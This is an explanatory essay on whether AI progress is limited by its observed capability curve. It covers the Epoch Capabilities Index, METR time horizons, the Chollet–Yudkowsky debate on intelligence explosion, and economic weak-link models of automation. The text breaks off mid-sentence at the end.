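# Is AI progress bounded by its observed capability curve, and would removing its bottlenecks bring gradual gains or jumps?

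## What the claim says and how progress is measured

People who forecast artificial intelligence usually start from a capability curve, which plots what the best AI systems can do over time. These curves have risen fairly steadily for several years, but forecasters disagree about what that means for the future. Some hold that AI cannot improve much faster than it has so far, because real-world data, computing power and new algorithms each limit it. Any of these can be a bottleneck, an input or step so scarce or slow that improving the others adds little until it improves too. On this view, gains arrive gradually because when researchers clear one bottleneck, another limits progress.

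That position makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The speed claim is that AI cannot improve much faster than the observed curve. The smoothness claim is that clearing bottlenecks one by one gives continuous progress, in which slightly lower levels of capability come before each new level and no large sudden step occurs. If progress tripled its pace next year through many small improvements, the speed claim would be false but the smoothness claim would still hold. If instead one discovery brought three years' worth of gains in a week and the old pace then returned, the smoothness claim would be false, but the average pace over twenty years would be only about 15 per cent above the old one.

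### What "bounded by the curve" can mean

In its mildest sense, the claim that AI progress is bounded by its observed capability curve means that the curve is the best available forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes such a forecast by fitting a straight line to the scores of models that led the field when they came out, then extending it by three years. The paper calls this forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend. Slower growth in computing power could slow the trend, for example, and AI systems that speed up AI research could speed it up. A forecast like this can be wrong without refuting any theory. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at the evaluation organisation METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can manage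 and guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too low.

A stronger version of the claim is that the curve is a ceiling, so progress cannot go much faster than the observed rate whatever developers do, even if they hand research over to AI. The record alone cannot establish this, because it covers only the rates developers reached with the staff, chips and methods of the time. Establishing a ceiling would also require an argument that no other mix would have done much better.

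The curve may also reflect bottlenecks being removed one after another, in which case its slope is the rate at which they are removed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, describes a version of this idea in which progress comes largely from companies buying more chips, though its author suspects that progress depends less on chips than many assume. Beyond 2030, further growth in those purchases would cost trillions of dollars, so progress should then slow. By the same reasoning, the curve would steepen if bottlenecks were removed faster, most obviously by AI that does research. Anyone who says progress is "bounded" in this sense still needs to explain what determines how fast bottlenecks are removed.

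### Speed and continuity

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, points out that they often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably. The chapter defines speed as how quickly capabilities improve, and describes continuity as closer to a measure of surprise. A fast or slow takeoff can therefore be either continuous or discontinuous. The hypothetical cases below use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, or standard tests. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had recently been rising by about 14 points a year.

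| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | The best score goes on rising 14 points a year, a few points per release. | One release adds 42 points at a stroke. Afterwards the old 14 points a year resume. |
| **Fast** | The yearly rise doubles to 28 points, then 56, then 112, but releases come so often that each beats the last by only a few points. | One release adds 42 points at a stroke, and the new system then improves its successors so quickly that the yearly rise keeps doubling. |

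The size of a discontinuity is the sudden gain divided by the yearly gain that came before it. If scores had been rising 14 points a year, a jump of 42 points would equal three years of progress. Most new records are much smaller gains. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best ECI score from 169 to 174, which equalled about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Part of that gain was expected anyway, given the time since the previous record.

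ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs might let AI manage eight-hour software tasks by August 2025. The best model that month, OpenAI's GPT-5, managed tasks of a little over two hours. The difference is about a year of progress at the long-run rate, in which task length doubled every seven months. Developers did scale up their training runs, but no very large jump followed.

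Measuring a jump in years of progress avoids the need to explain what a point of capability is worth, but the result still depends on the choice of scale. This is because one has to extend the old trend through levels no system has reached, and a trend that is straight on one scale bends on another. Ho and colleagues estimate that a typical year's gain at the frontier corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long. That growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster who expected task length to grow by a fixed number of hours each year would see a leap every year.

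The same unit can measure the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, imagines AI that does all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology would make per calendar year. On a fast view, centuries' worth could arrive within months or even days once AI had finished improving its own software. On what Cotra calls a slow view, AI must first automate the physical supply chain behind it, and the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or not at all, so even this slow view is fast by comparison. Other accounts measure speed differently, such as Paul Christiano's 2018 account of gradual takeoff, which uses world economic output.

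The two answers together determine how much warning society gets. Faster progress leaves less time to react. If progress is continuous, weaker versions of a dangerous ability appear first, so developers can try their safety measures on systems that do less harm when the measures fail. The answers also matter for the balance of power. Cotra notes that if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else.

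### The three inputs and Good's argument

Data are the text, code and records of trial and error that a model learns from. Developers need computing power to train a model, to run it, and to test ideas for the next one (experiment compute). Algorithms are the methods for training and using models, and better ones get more out of the same chips. Forecasters often combine computing power and algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer uses ten times the computing power, with a method that needs a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

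Efficiency is harder to measure than computing power because it has to be inferred. Ho and colleagues write a model's capability as C = k log F + b, where F is the number of calculations in training, k is how much capability rises when F is multiplied by a given amount, and b is the quality of the training recipe. They estimate k by comparing Meta's Llama models within families that share a recipe but differ in size, and get an average of 0.168. With that value, b rises by 0.297 a year for leading models, so the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

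The uncertainty range is very wide, from no improvement to a factor of fifty. Because a recipe includes its training data, b reflects better data as well as better algorithms. If the central estimate is right, better recipes alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year with training compute held fixed, somewhat more than half of the 0.55 units a year by which the frontier has risen. Recipes might not keep improving at that rate if chips became scarce, because researchers find better recipes partly by running experiments on chips.

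The case for expecting much faster progress goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This loop, in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps to build better AI again, is now called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion happens if the loop is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up by itself.

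Good's premises do not fully support that last step. They give a reason to expect a better machine, but not how much better it will be or how long it will take to build. If every round doubled ability and took half as long as the one before, progress would explode. If every round had to wait a year for new chips, or brought a smaller gain than the last, the loop would still run, but the capability curve might look much as it does today. The dispute over bottlenecks is largely about the size and speed of these improvements, which is also why METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the loop inside a company.

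### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the top. Scores on most benchmarks go from near zero to near the top within a year or two. The ECI combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it is based on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

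In Ho and colleagues' version, a model's score on a benchmark equals S(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model one unit above that scores about 73 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with both. The fit uses no dates or figures for computing power, so the nearly straight rise it shows in the best capability scores over time was not assumed in advance.

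The equation does not set the scale's zero point or unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that relies on the index, reports that Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied. Differences of a few points mean little. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores together as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested the model.

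A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives that model 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where a Claude model that ranked lower overall beat it. The index omits price and speed, and Ho and colleagues suspect that its benchmarks favour mathematics and reasoning. The spacing between scores also depends partly on the statistical method. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the intervals to IQ points, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. This matters for any argument based on the shape of the curve. A high score does not guarantee useful work, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,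 tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's offices, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

### The METR time horizon

METR uses a more natural unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating an AI system by the length of task it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI system then attempts the same task six times. METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

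The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an AI system can work unattended. It also doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and succeeded inconsistently on the rest.

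Almost all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different absolute levels. The human times are for people new to the project, who are slower than colleagues familiar with it. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically.

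Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between the benchmark and ordinary work. At 80 per cent success, the horizons inferred from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons, so some of the gap may be error in converting scores to horizons, but its direction agrees with METR's findings on messy tasks.

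The latest time horizon is hard to state because the best models are nearly beyond the range the test can measure. Cotra reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that the test's tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential rise continued for some abilities, but that models lagged on work that required judgement. For example, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

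Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Cotra observes that a month of software work usually splits into pieces that several people can do in parallel, so a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle much larger projects by dividing them up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

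For arguments about the pace of progress, the slope of the trend matters more than its level, and the slope seems more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The check could not cover the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

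## The view that a steady curve reveals a speed limit

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, even though developers changed their chips, their training methods and the kind of model they built. Some forecasters infer from this regularity that AI progress has a speed limit. They argue that if progress could go much faster, it would sometimes have done so.

### The argument from steadiness

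If only a shortage of good ideas held AI back, progress should be as irregular as the arrival of those ideas, with a hundredfold gain in one year and almost nothing in the next three. A record without such swings suggests that something evens out the effects of discoveries. When a discovery makes one part of the work ten times faster, the other parts take as long as before, so the total improves by about the usual amount. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's Law), although successive doublings depended on very different inventions.

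The argument is strongest when it accounts for developers' freedom to choose which bottleneck to work on. A company short of data can buy more chips, and a company short of chips can hire researchers to use its existing ones better. Rich companies in close competition have a strong incentive to remove whichever bottleneck is cheapest to remove. The slope of the observed curve therefore already includes the effect of removing bottlenecks, and anyone who expects removing the next one to speed up progress should explain why removing the earlier ones did not.

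In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR's Joel Becker finds that AI improves at a strikingly similar rate on different kinds of task, even where its level of ability differs greatly. A shared limit would explain this, but so would a shared input, such as computing power. Becker also warns that METR's trend rests on about 20 effective data points, too few to tell a change of slope from noise with confidence.

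A 2010 forum post, *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion), named the regularity the "curve of capability". Under this rule, each doubling of an input yields roughly the same gain. For example, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points to a chess program. The rule also applies to the feedback loop in computer design, which has not led to runaway growth. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, but each new generation takes twice the computing power to design in the same time, which uses up the advantage of having faster computers.

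The post's account of the board game Go is evidence against this view. The strongest Go programs of the 1990s relied on hand-written knowledge, and some gained nothing from faster processors. After programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it, each doubling of computing power brought a steady gain. The rate of improvement depended on the method, and nobody could have predicted it from the earlier flat record. A reader of the post added an example from cryptography. When RSA-129, a 129-digit number, was posed as a factoring challenge, estimates that allowed for faster computers still put the answer hundreds of years away. Better algorithms let mathematicians factor it within two decades.

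### Chollet's argument from science

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, applied the argument to science as a whole in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted and answered it passage by passage the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet argues that intelligence works only as part of a larger system. People think with bodies, tools, language and other people's knowledge, so improving the brain alone would achieve as little as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. No individual could build a superhuman AI, but civilisation might, using its books, computers and institutions. Civilisation also uses these to make better ones, so recursive self-improvement has been going on for a long time, and science may be the closest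 existing example. If this kind of loop made progress accelerate explosively, it should have done so in science. Chollet finds that science has advanced at a roughly linear pace, and he expects AI to join the loop without changing that pace much.

Chollet explained the mechanism in a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, using the example of a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air resistance would cap its speed, and without air, another limit would take over. In science, a growing stock of knowledge takes longer to learn, a larger community takes more effort to coordinate, and new experiments need more expensive equipment because researchers have already done the easy ones. He adds that investment adjusts to keep progress linear because the scientific community expects linear progress. This weakens the case for a speed limit, because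 the pace could change if expectations did.

The evidence for linear progress rests partly on judgement. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) guessed that physics advanced slightly less from 1940 to 1990 than in the fifty years before, despite far greater resources. He later cited a 2018 article in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked experts to rate major discoveries and found no rise in their significance over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides firmer evidence that progress takes increasing effort. Keeping up Moore's Law now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

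Chollet's 2012 essay also models a new field as 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same amount of effort available, and take the best remaining combination of discoveries. Averaged over 100 simulations, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline and concludes that exponentially growing resources only offset it, so progress is linear.

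The three figures do not decline exponentially. If they did, each would be the same fraction of the one before, but the second is 39 per cent of the first and the third is 79 per cent of the second. They are closer to a square-root rule, in which quadrupling total effort doubles total impact. Starting from 801, that rule predicts 332 and 255 for the next two researchers. Under this rule, if effort grows exponentially, impact also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until the field starts to run out of discoveries.

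Chollet then applies the exponential decline to an AI that studies AI. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The total the AI can learn is therefore finite, its speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. This conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that the stock of discoveries is finite and their rewards shrink geometrically. Chollet acknowledges that progress could be exponential for a while if many large discoveries remained, and that fast enough growth in computing resources could make progress faster than linear.

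A loop can also fail to explode because each round returns too little. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a firm that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing and pays $5 million for a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself and cannot fund a growing amount of further research. Whether AI research returns more than this is an empirical question that slow loops in other fields cannot settle.

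### Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that this average includes worlds without any pattern, where a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. In the actual world, a method that learns a coin's bias from past tosses works for far more coins than one that always predicts 73 per cent heads, and a person who also notices repeating sequences can predict more still. This reply succeeds because some minds can be far more general than others in the world we live in.

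Chollet argues that people with exceptional IQs do not achieve exceptional control over their surroundings, so a superhuman AI would not either. Yudkowsky points out that human brains are all of nearly the same size and design, and so reveal little about a much larger or faster mind. Humans build rockets, which even the cleverest chimpanzees do not. This defeats the inference from human limits. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. This example is weaker evidence because Go has fixed rules, so the program could generate unlimited practice with perfect feedback, whereas much research has to wait for experiments.

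The exchange about bottlenecks is the closest to the present dispute. Chollet writes that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can run experiments only on computers, and supposes that progress might speed up 50 times. He estimates that making computers 1,000 times faster, with researchers unchanged, would speed it up at most 5 times. These figures are guesses, and Yudkowsky concedes a good deal to Chollet by assuming that 95 per cent of the researchers' extra speed adds nothing to progress. Even so, a fiftyfold gain would put AI far above the old curve. AI would stay on that curve only if faster researchers sped up progress hardly at all, and we cannot infer that from a record set at human speed.

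Yudkowsky also rejects the claim that self-improving systems cannot progress exponentially in practice. World economic output has grown exponentially, which means that every scarce input either kept up or was replaced by a substitute. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, likewise objects that civilisation has "already gone exponential". The objection is right, but exponential growth at a constant rate is not an explosion. Whether AI progress is linear also depends on the measure, since it is a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in time horizon.

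Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science itself has advanced linearly in recent history. He blames human bureaucracies and expects a single unified AI to avoid their failings, but he offers little argument that bureaucracies are the cause. Bloom and colleagues' evidence suggests another cause, that discoveries become harder to make. An AI would face that difficulty too, so Yudkowsky's reply doesn't refute this part of Chollet's case.

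The existence of bottlenecks does not show that progress will be slow, because a limit can lie far above the present rate. Yudkowsky gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot for a protective suit to help anyone near it. Neither he nor Chollet claims to have settled the matter. Yudkowsky says that his reply tests Chollet's arguments but does not make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, and Chollet said in the interview that his view was an intuition and "not like a mathematical proof of anything".

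### An explosion already under way

Some sceptics accept the term "intelligence explosion" but deny that it refers to anything new. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led self-driving work at Tesla, took this position on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He argued that an intelligence explosion has been under way for decades, as part of a centuries-long automation of work. In his view, compilers, search engines and code editors all helped engineers build the next generation of tools, and language models continue the series. Karpathy looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in figures for economic output and could not find it, because each spread so slowly that its effect blended into the same growth of about 2 per cent a year. He expects AI's effect to blend into that growth in the same way.

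The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that growth has sped up before, from about 0.2 to 2 per cent a year in the Industrial Revolution, without any single decisive invention. That shortened the time an economy takes to double from about 350 years to 35. Patel expects AI to bring another such change because it would supply labour itself, as if billions of skilled people had joined the workforce. Karpathy answered that computers had already taken over much human labour without changing the trend, and that Patel was assuming a sudden jump. But Patel had described growth speeding up without a jump, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy doubted the quality of records from before the Industrial Revolution, and said he was willing to be convinced either way.

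Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objects that Karpathy partly denies the premise of Patel's question. Patel asked about AI that could replace a researcher entirely, and Karpathy answered by describing tools that do some tasks and fail at others. Karpathy's forecast is reasonable if AI remains that kind of tool, but it is little guide to what would happen if AI took over the whole job.

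As with Good's argument, the presence of a loop does not determine its speed. One commenter in an early discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias insisted, much as Karpathy does, that the computer industry had been improving itself for decades, but still expected the loop to run much faster once humans dropped out of it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to take that expectation seriously. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to complete the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, and it cannot shrink that far while people do essential parts of the work. We would therefore expect decades of steady progress with people in the loop whether or not progress would speed up without them.

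### Inputs that grow exponentially

A straight line can also come from steadily growing inputs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) examines this for manufacturing costs. Under Wright's Law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If production grows exponentially, so does that total, and costs fall at a steady rate over time, as a generalised Moore's Law would predict. Even when yearly production is erratic, the total grows smoothly, because one unusual year adds little to the sum of all earlier years. A curve can therefore lack erratic years without a speed limit.

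Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build the same idea into a model of AI. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments. In the long run this gives two relations:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

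Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If both kinds of computing power grow at the same steady rate, the horizon also grows at a steady rate, and halving their growth rate halves the horizon's.

The model requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, and they do not regard the result as decisive. They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting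 projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

Those delays depend on the assumption that only computing power limits algorithmic research. That assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers' labour as an input, the slope also depends on how fast labour grows, and AI that does research could make that labour grow very fast. Becker has since written that remarkable milestones will probably arrive before any slowdown in computing power matters.

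To illustrate how much the slope could change, suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. In powers of ten, the two rates add up to 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 a year. Assume, as Ho and colleagues' equation does, that capability rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

If algorithms advanced twice as fast while training compute grew as before, their contribution would rise to 0.95 and the total to 1.56, which is 1.44 times the old pace. An ECI score that had been rising by 14 points a year would rise by about 20. Doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone would require a total of 2.16, with algorithms contributing 1.56. Algorithms would need to advance at about 3.3 times their old pace, multiplying efficiency by 36 each year instead of by 3.

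The result depends on how much algorithms contribute today. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, all roughly 3 to 4 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for ten times or more, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. MIRI's range includes gains from post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial run on large amounts of data. For growth in training compute, the table keeps the illustrative figure of 4 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6.

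| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithms' share of progress | Overall pace if algorithms advance twice as fast | Algorithmic speed-up needed to double the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 44% | 1.44× | 3.3× |
| 6× | 56% | 1.56× | 2.8× |
| 10× | 62% | 1.62× | 2.6× |
| 60× | 75% | 1.75× | 2.3× |

Even at the highest estimate, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress does not double the overall rate of progress. This gives the steadiness argument some support, because a large improvement in one input produces a smaller one overall. But the arithmetic does not rule out algorithms advancing 3 or 10 times as fast. If training compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling and algorithms kept their pace, progress would run at 72 per cent of its old speed. If algorithms slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it would run at 50 per cent. In either case, buying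 fewer chips would slow progress, but it would not by itself lower a ceiling on how fast progress could go.

### Forecasting from a steady trend

A steady trend is still a good basis for a forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on 53 technologies by predicting each one's later costs using only its earlier ones. Their model adds a random shock each year to an average rate of change. The shocks accumulate, so a forecast ten years ahead is much less certain than one for next year, and costs can end up on either side of the trend. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Over longer periods, even computing hardware improved faster than exponentially, and they suggest that Moore's Law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

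In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander proposes that when nobody understands what causes a trend, people should by default expect it to last, on average, about as long again as it already has. If the current period of AI scaling began in 2019, it would have about seven more years, with a 22 per cent chance that the trend changes within two. Alexander is answering people who expect AI to level off soon, but the calculation applies equally if the trend changes by steepening.

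AI's capability curve has already steepened by some measures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dates the ECI's current slope from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and estimates a slope of only 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. A forecast that treated the earlier slope as a ceiling would have been wrong within months, even though no input had become unlimited.

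A steady capability curve is better evidence of how smooth progress is than of how fast it could be. Years without a large jump are direct evidence that large jumps are uncommon under the conditions of those years. Evidence of a speed limit would have to come from periods when the inputs grew much faster and capability did not. OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 contains no such period, because its computing power and its models' time horizons both rose at nearly constant rates.

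## What happens in economic models when bottlenecks are removed one after another

Economists have long studied how machines take over work one task at a time while the remaining tasks limit total output. Several now apply the same equations to AI. Gains arrive gradually in all of these models, but their speed varies widely. In some simulations economic growth barely changes for fifty years, while in others AI goes from doing a fifth of all mental work to doing all of it in about three years.

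### The weak-link formula

A car factory needs engines, brakes and windscreens, and extra engines do not make up for missing brakes. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits output as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this with a standard formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

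Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks. Each α is the importance of its task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as its output grows. Even infinite output of one task leaves total output finite, because the terms for the other tasks remain.

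The arithmetic is simplest at σ = 0.5, where the exponent is −1:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

In a competitive market, each task's share of the right-hand side equals its share of total costs, s. If the task becomes k times as productive and nothing else changes, its part shrinks from s to s/k, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/k). If the task becomes infinitely productive, that factor is 1/(1 − s).

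Computer designers know the same expression as Amdahl's law. If a program spends a third of its running time on one step, making that step instantaneous still leaves the other two-thirds, so the program runs 1.5 times as fast. At other values of σ, the gain is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Share of costs that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
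| 2% (about the share of software in US output) | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| One third (about half of all pay) | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| 95% | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

Jones and Tonetti use the middle row to illustrate AI that does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.5, output would rise by half. Spread over ten years, that would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, and the boost would then end.

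This calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs, and the gains would be larger if people did. If all the workers and machines freed by automation moved to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks would have 1/(1 − s) times the resources, and output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). At σ = 0.5, automating a third of the work would then multiply output by 2.25 instead of 1.5.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for the economy as a whole. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates also include the effect of firms automating new tasks, so Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower. Spending on computers also suggests a low σ. Computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other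 inputs, its share should have risen. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. None of this evidence measures σ within AI research, where it could be quite different.

Suppose the formula has ten equally important tasks with σ = 0.5, and one more task becomes infinitely productive each year while no workers move between tasks. Output rises by 11 per cent in the first year, 20 per cent in the fifth and 100 per cent in the ninth, then by even more when the last task becomes infinitely productive. Removing bottlenecks at an even pace therefore makes growth accelerate. Growth stays steady only if the number removed each year shrinks in proportion to the number left.

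### Steady automation and steady growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models that steady case, with machines taking over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do each year. If the fraction is 1 per cent, then after about 70 years half as many tasks need people, and each of those tasks has twice as many workers. At σ = 0.5, automation at this rate has the same effect as a workforce growing by 2 per cent a year. One percentage point comes from more workers on each remaining task, and the other from fewer tasks that depend on people.

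When bottlenecks are removed one after another in these models, output per person settles into steady growth, even though machines end up doing nearly everything. In one simulation, the share of income going to the owners of machines levels off at about a third. People earn the other two-thirds for a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero, because whatever machines make becomes cheap and spending shifts to what remains scarce. Economists call this shift Baumol's cost disease. Farming is the usual example, since its share of the economy shrank as its productivity rose.

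The same reasoning applies to research. If machines take over some research tasks once and then no more, the stock of ideas ends up larger than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate does not change. If they keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks, the long-run rate is

growth of ideas = (growth from automation + growth in the number of researchers) / (1 − φ)

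where φ measures how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones. A fixed number of researchers can therefore sustain steady progress, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

The result depends on several conditions:

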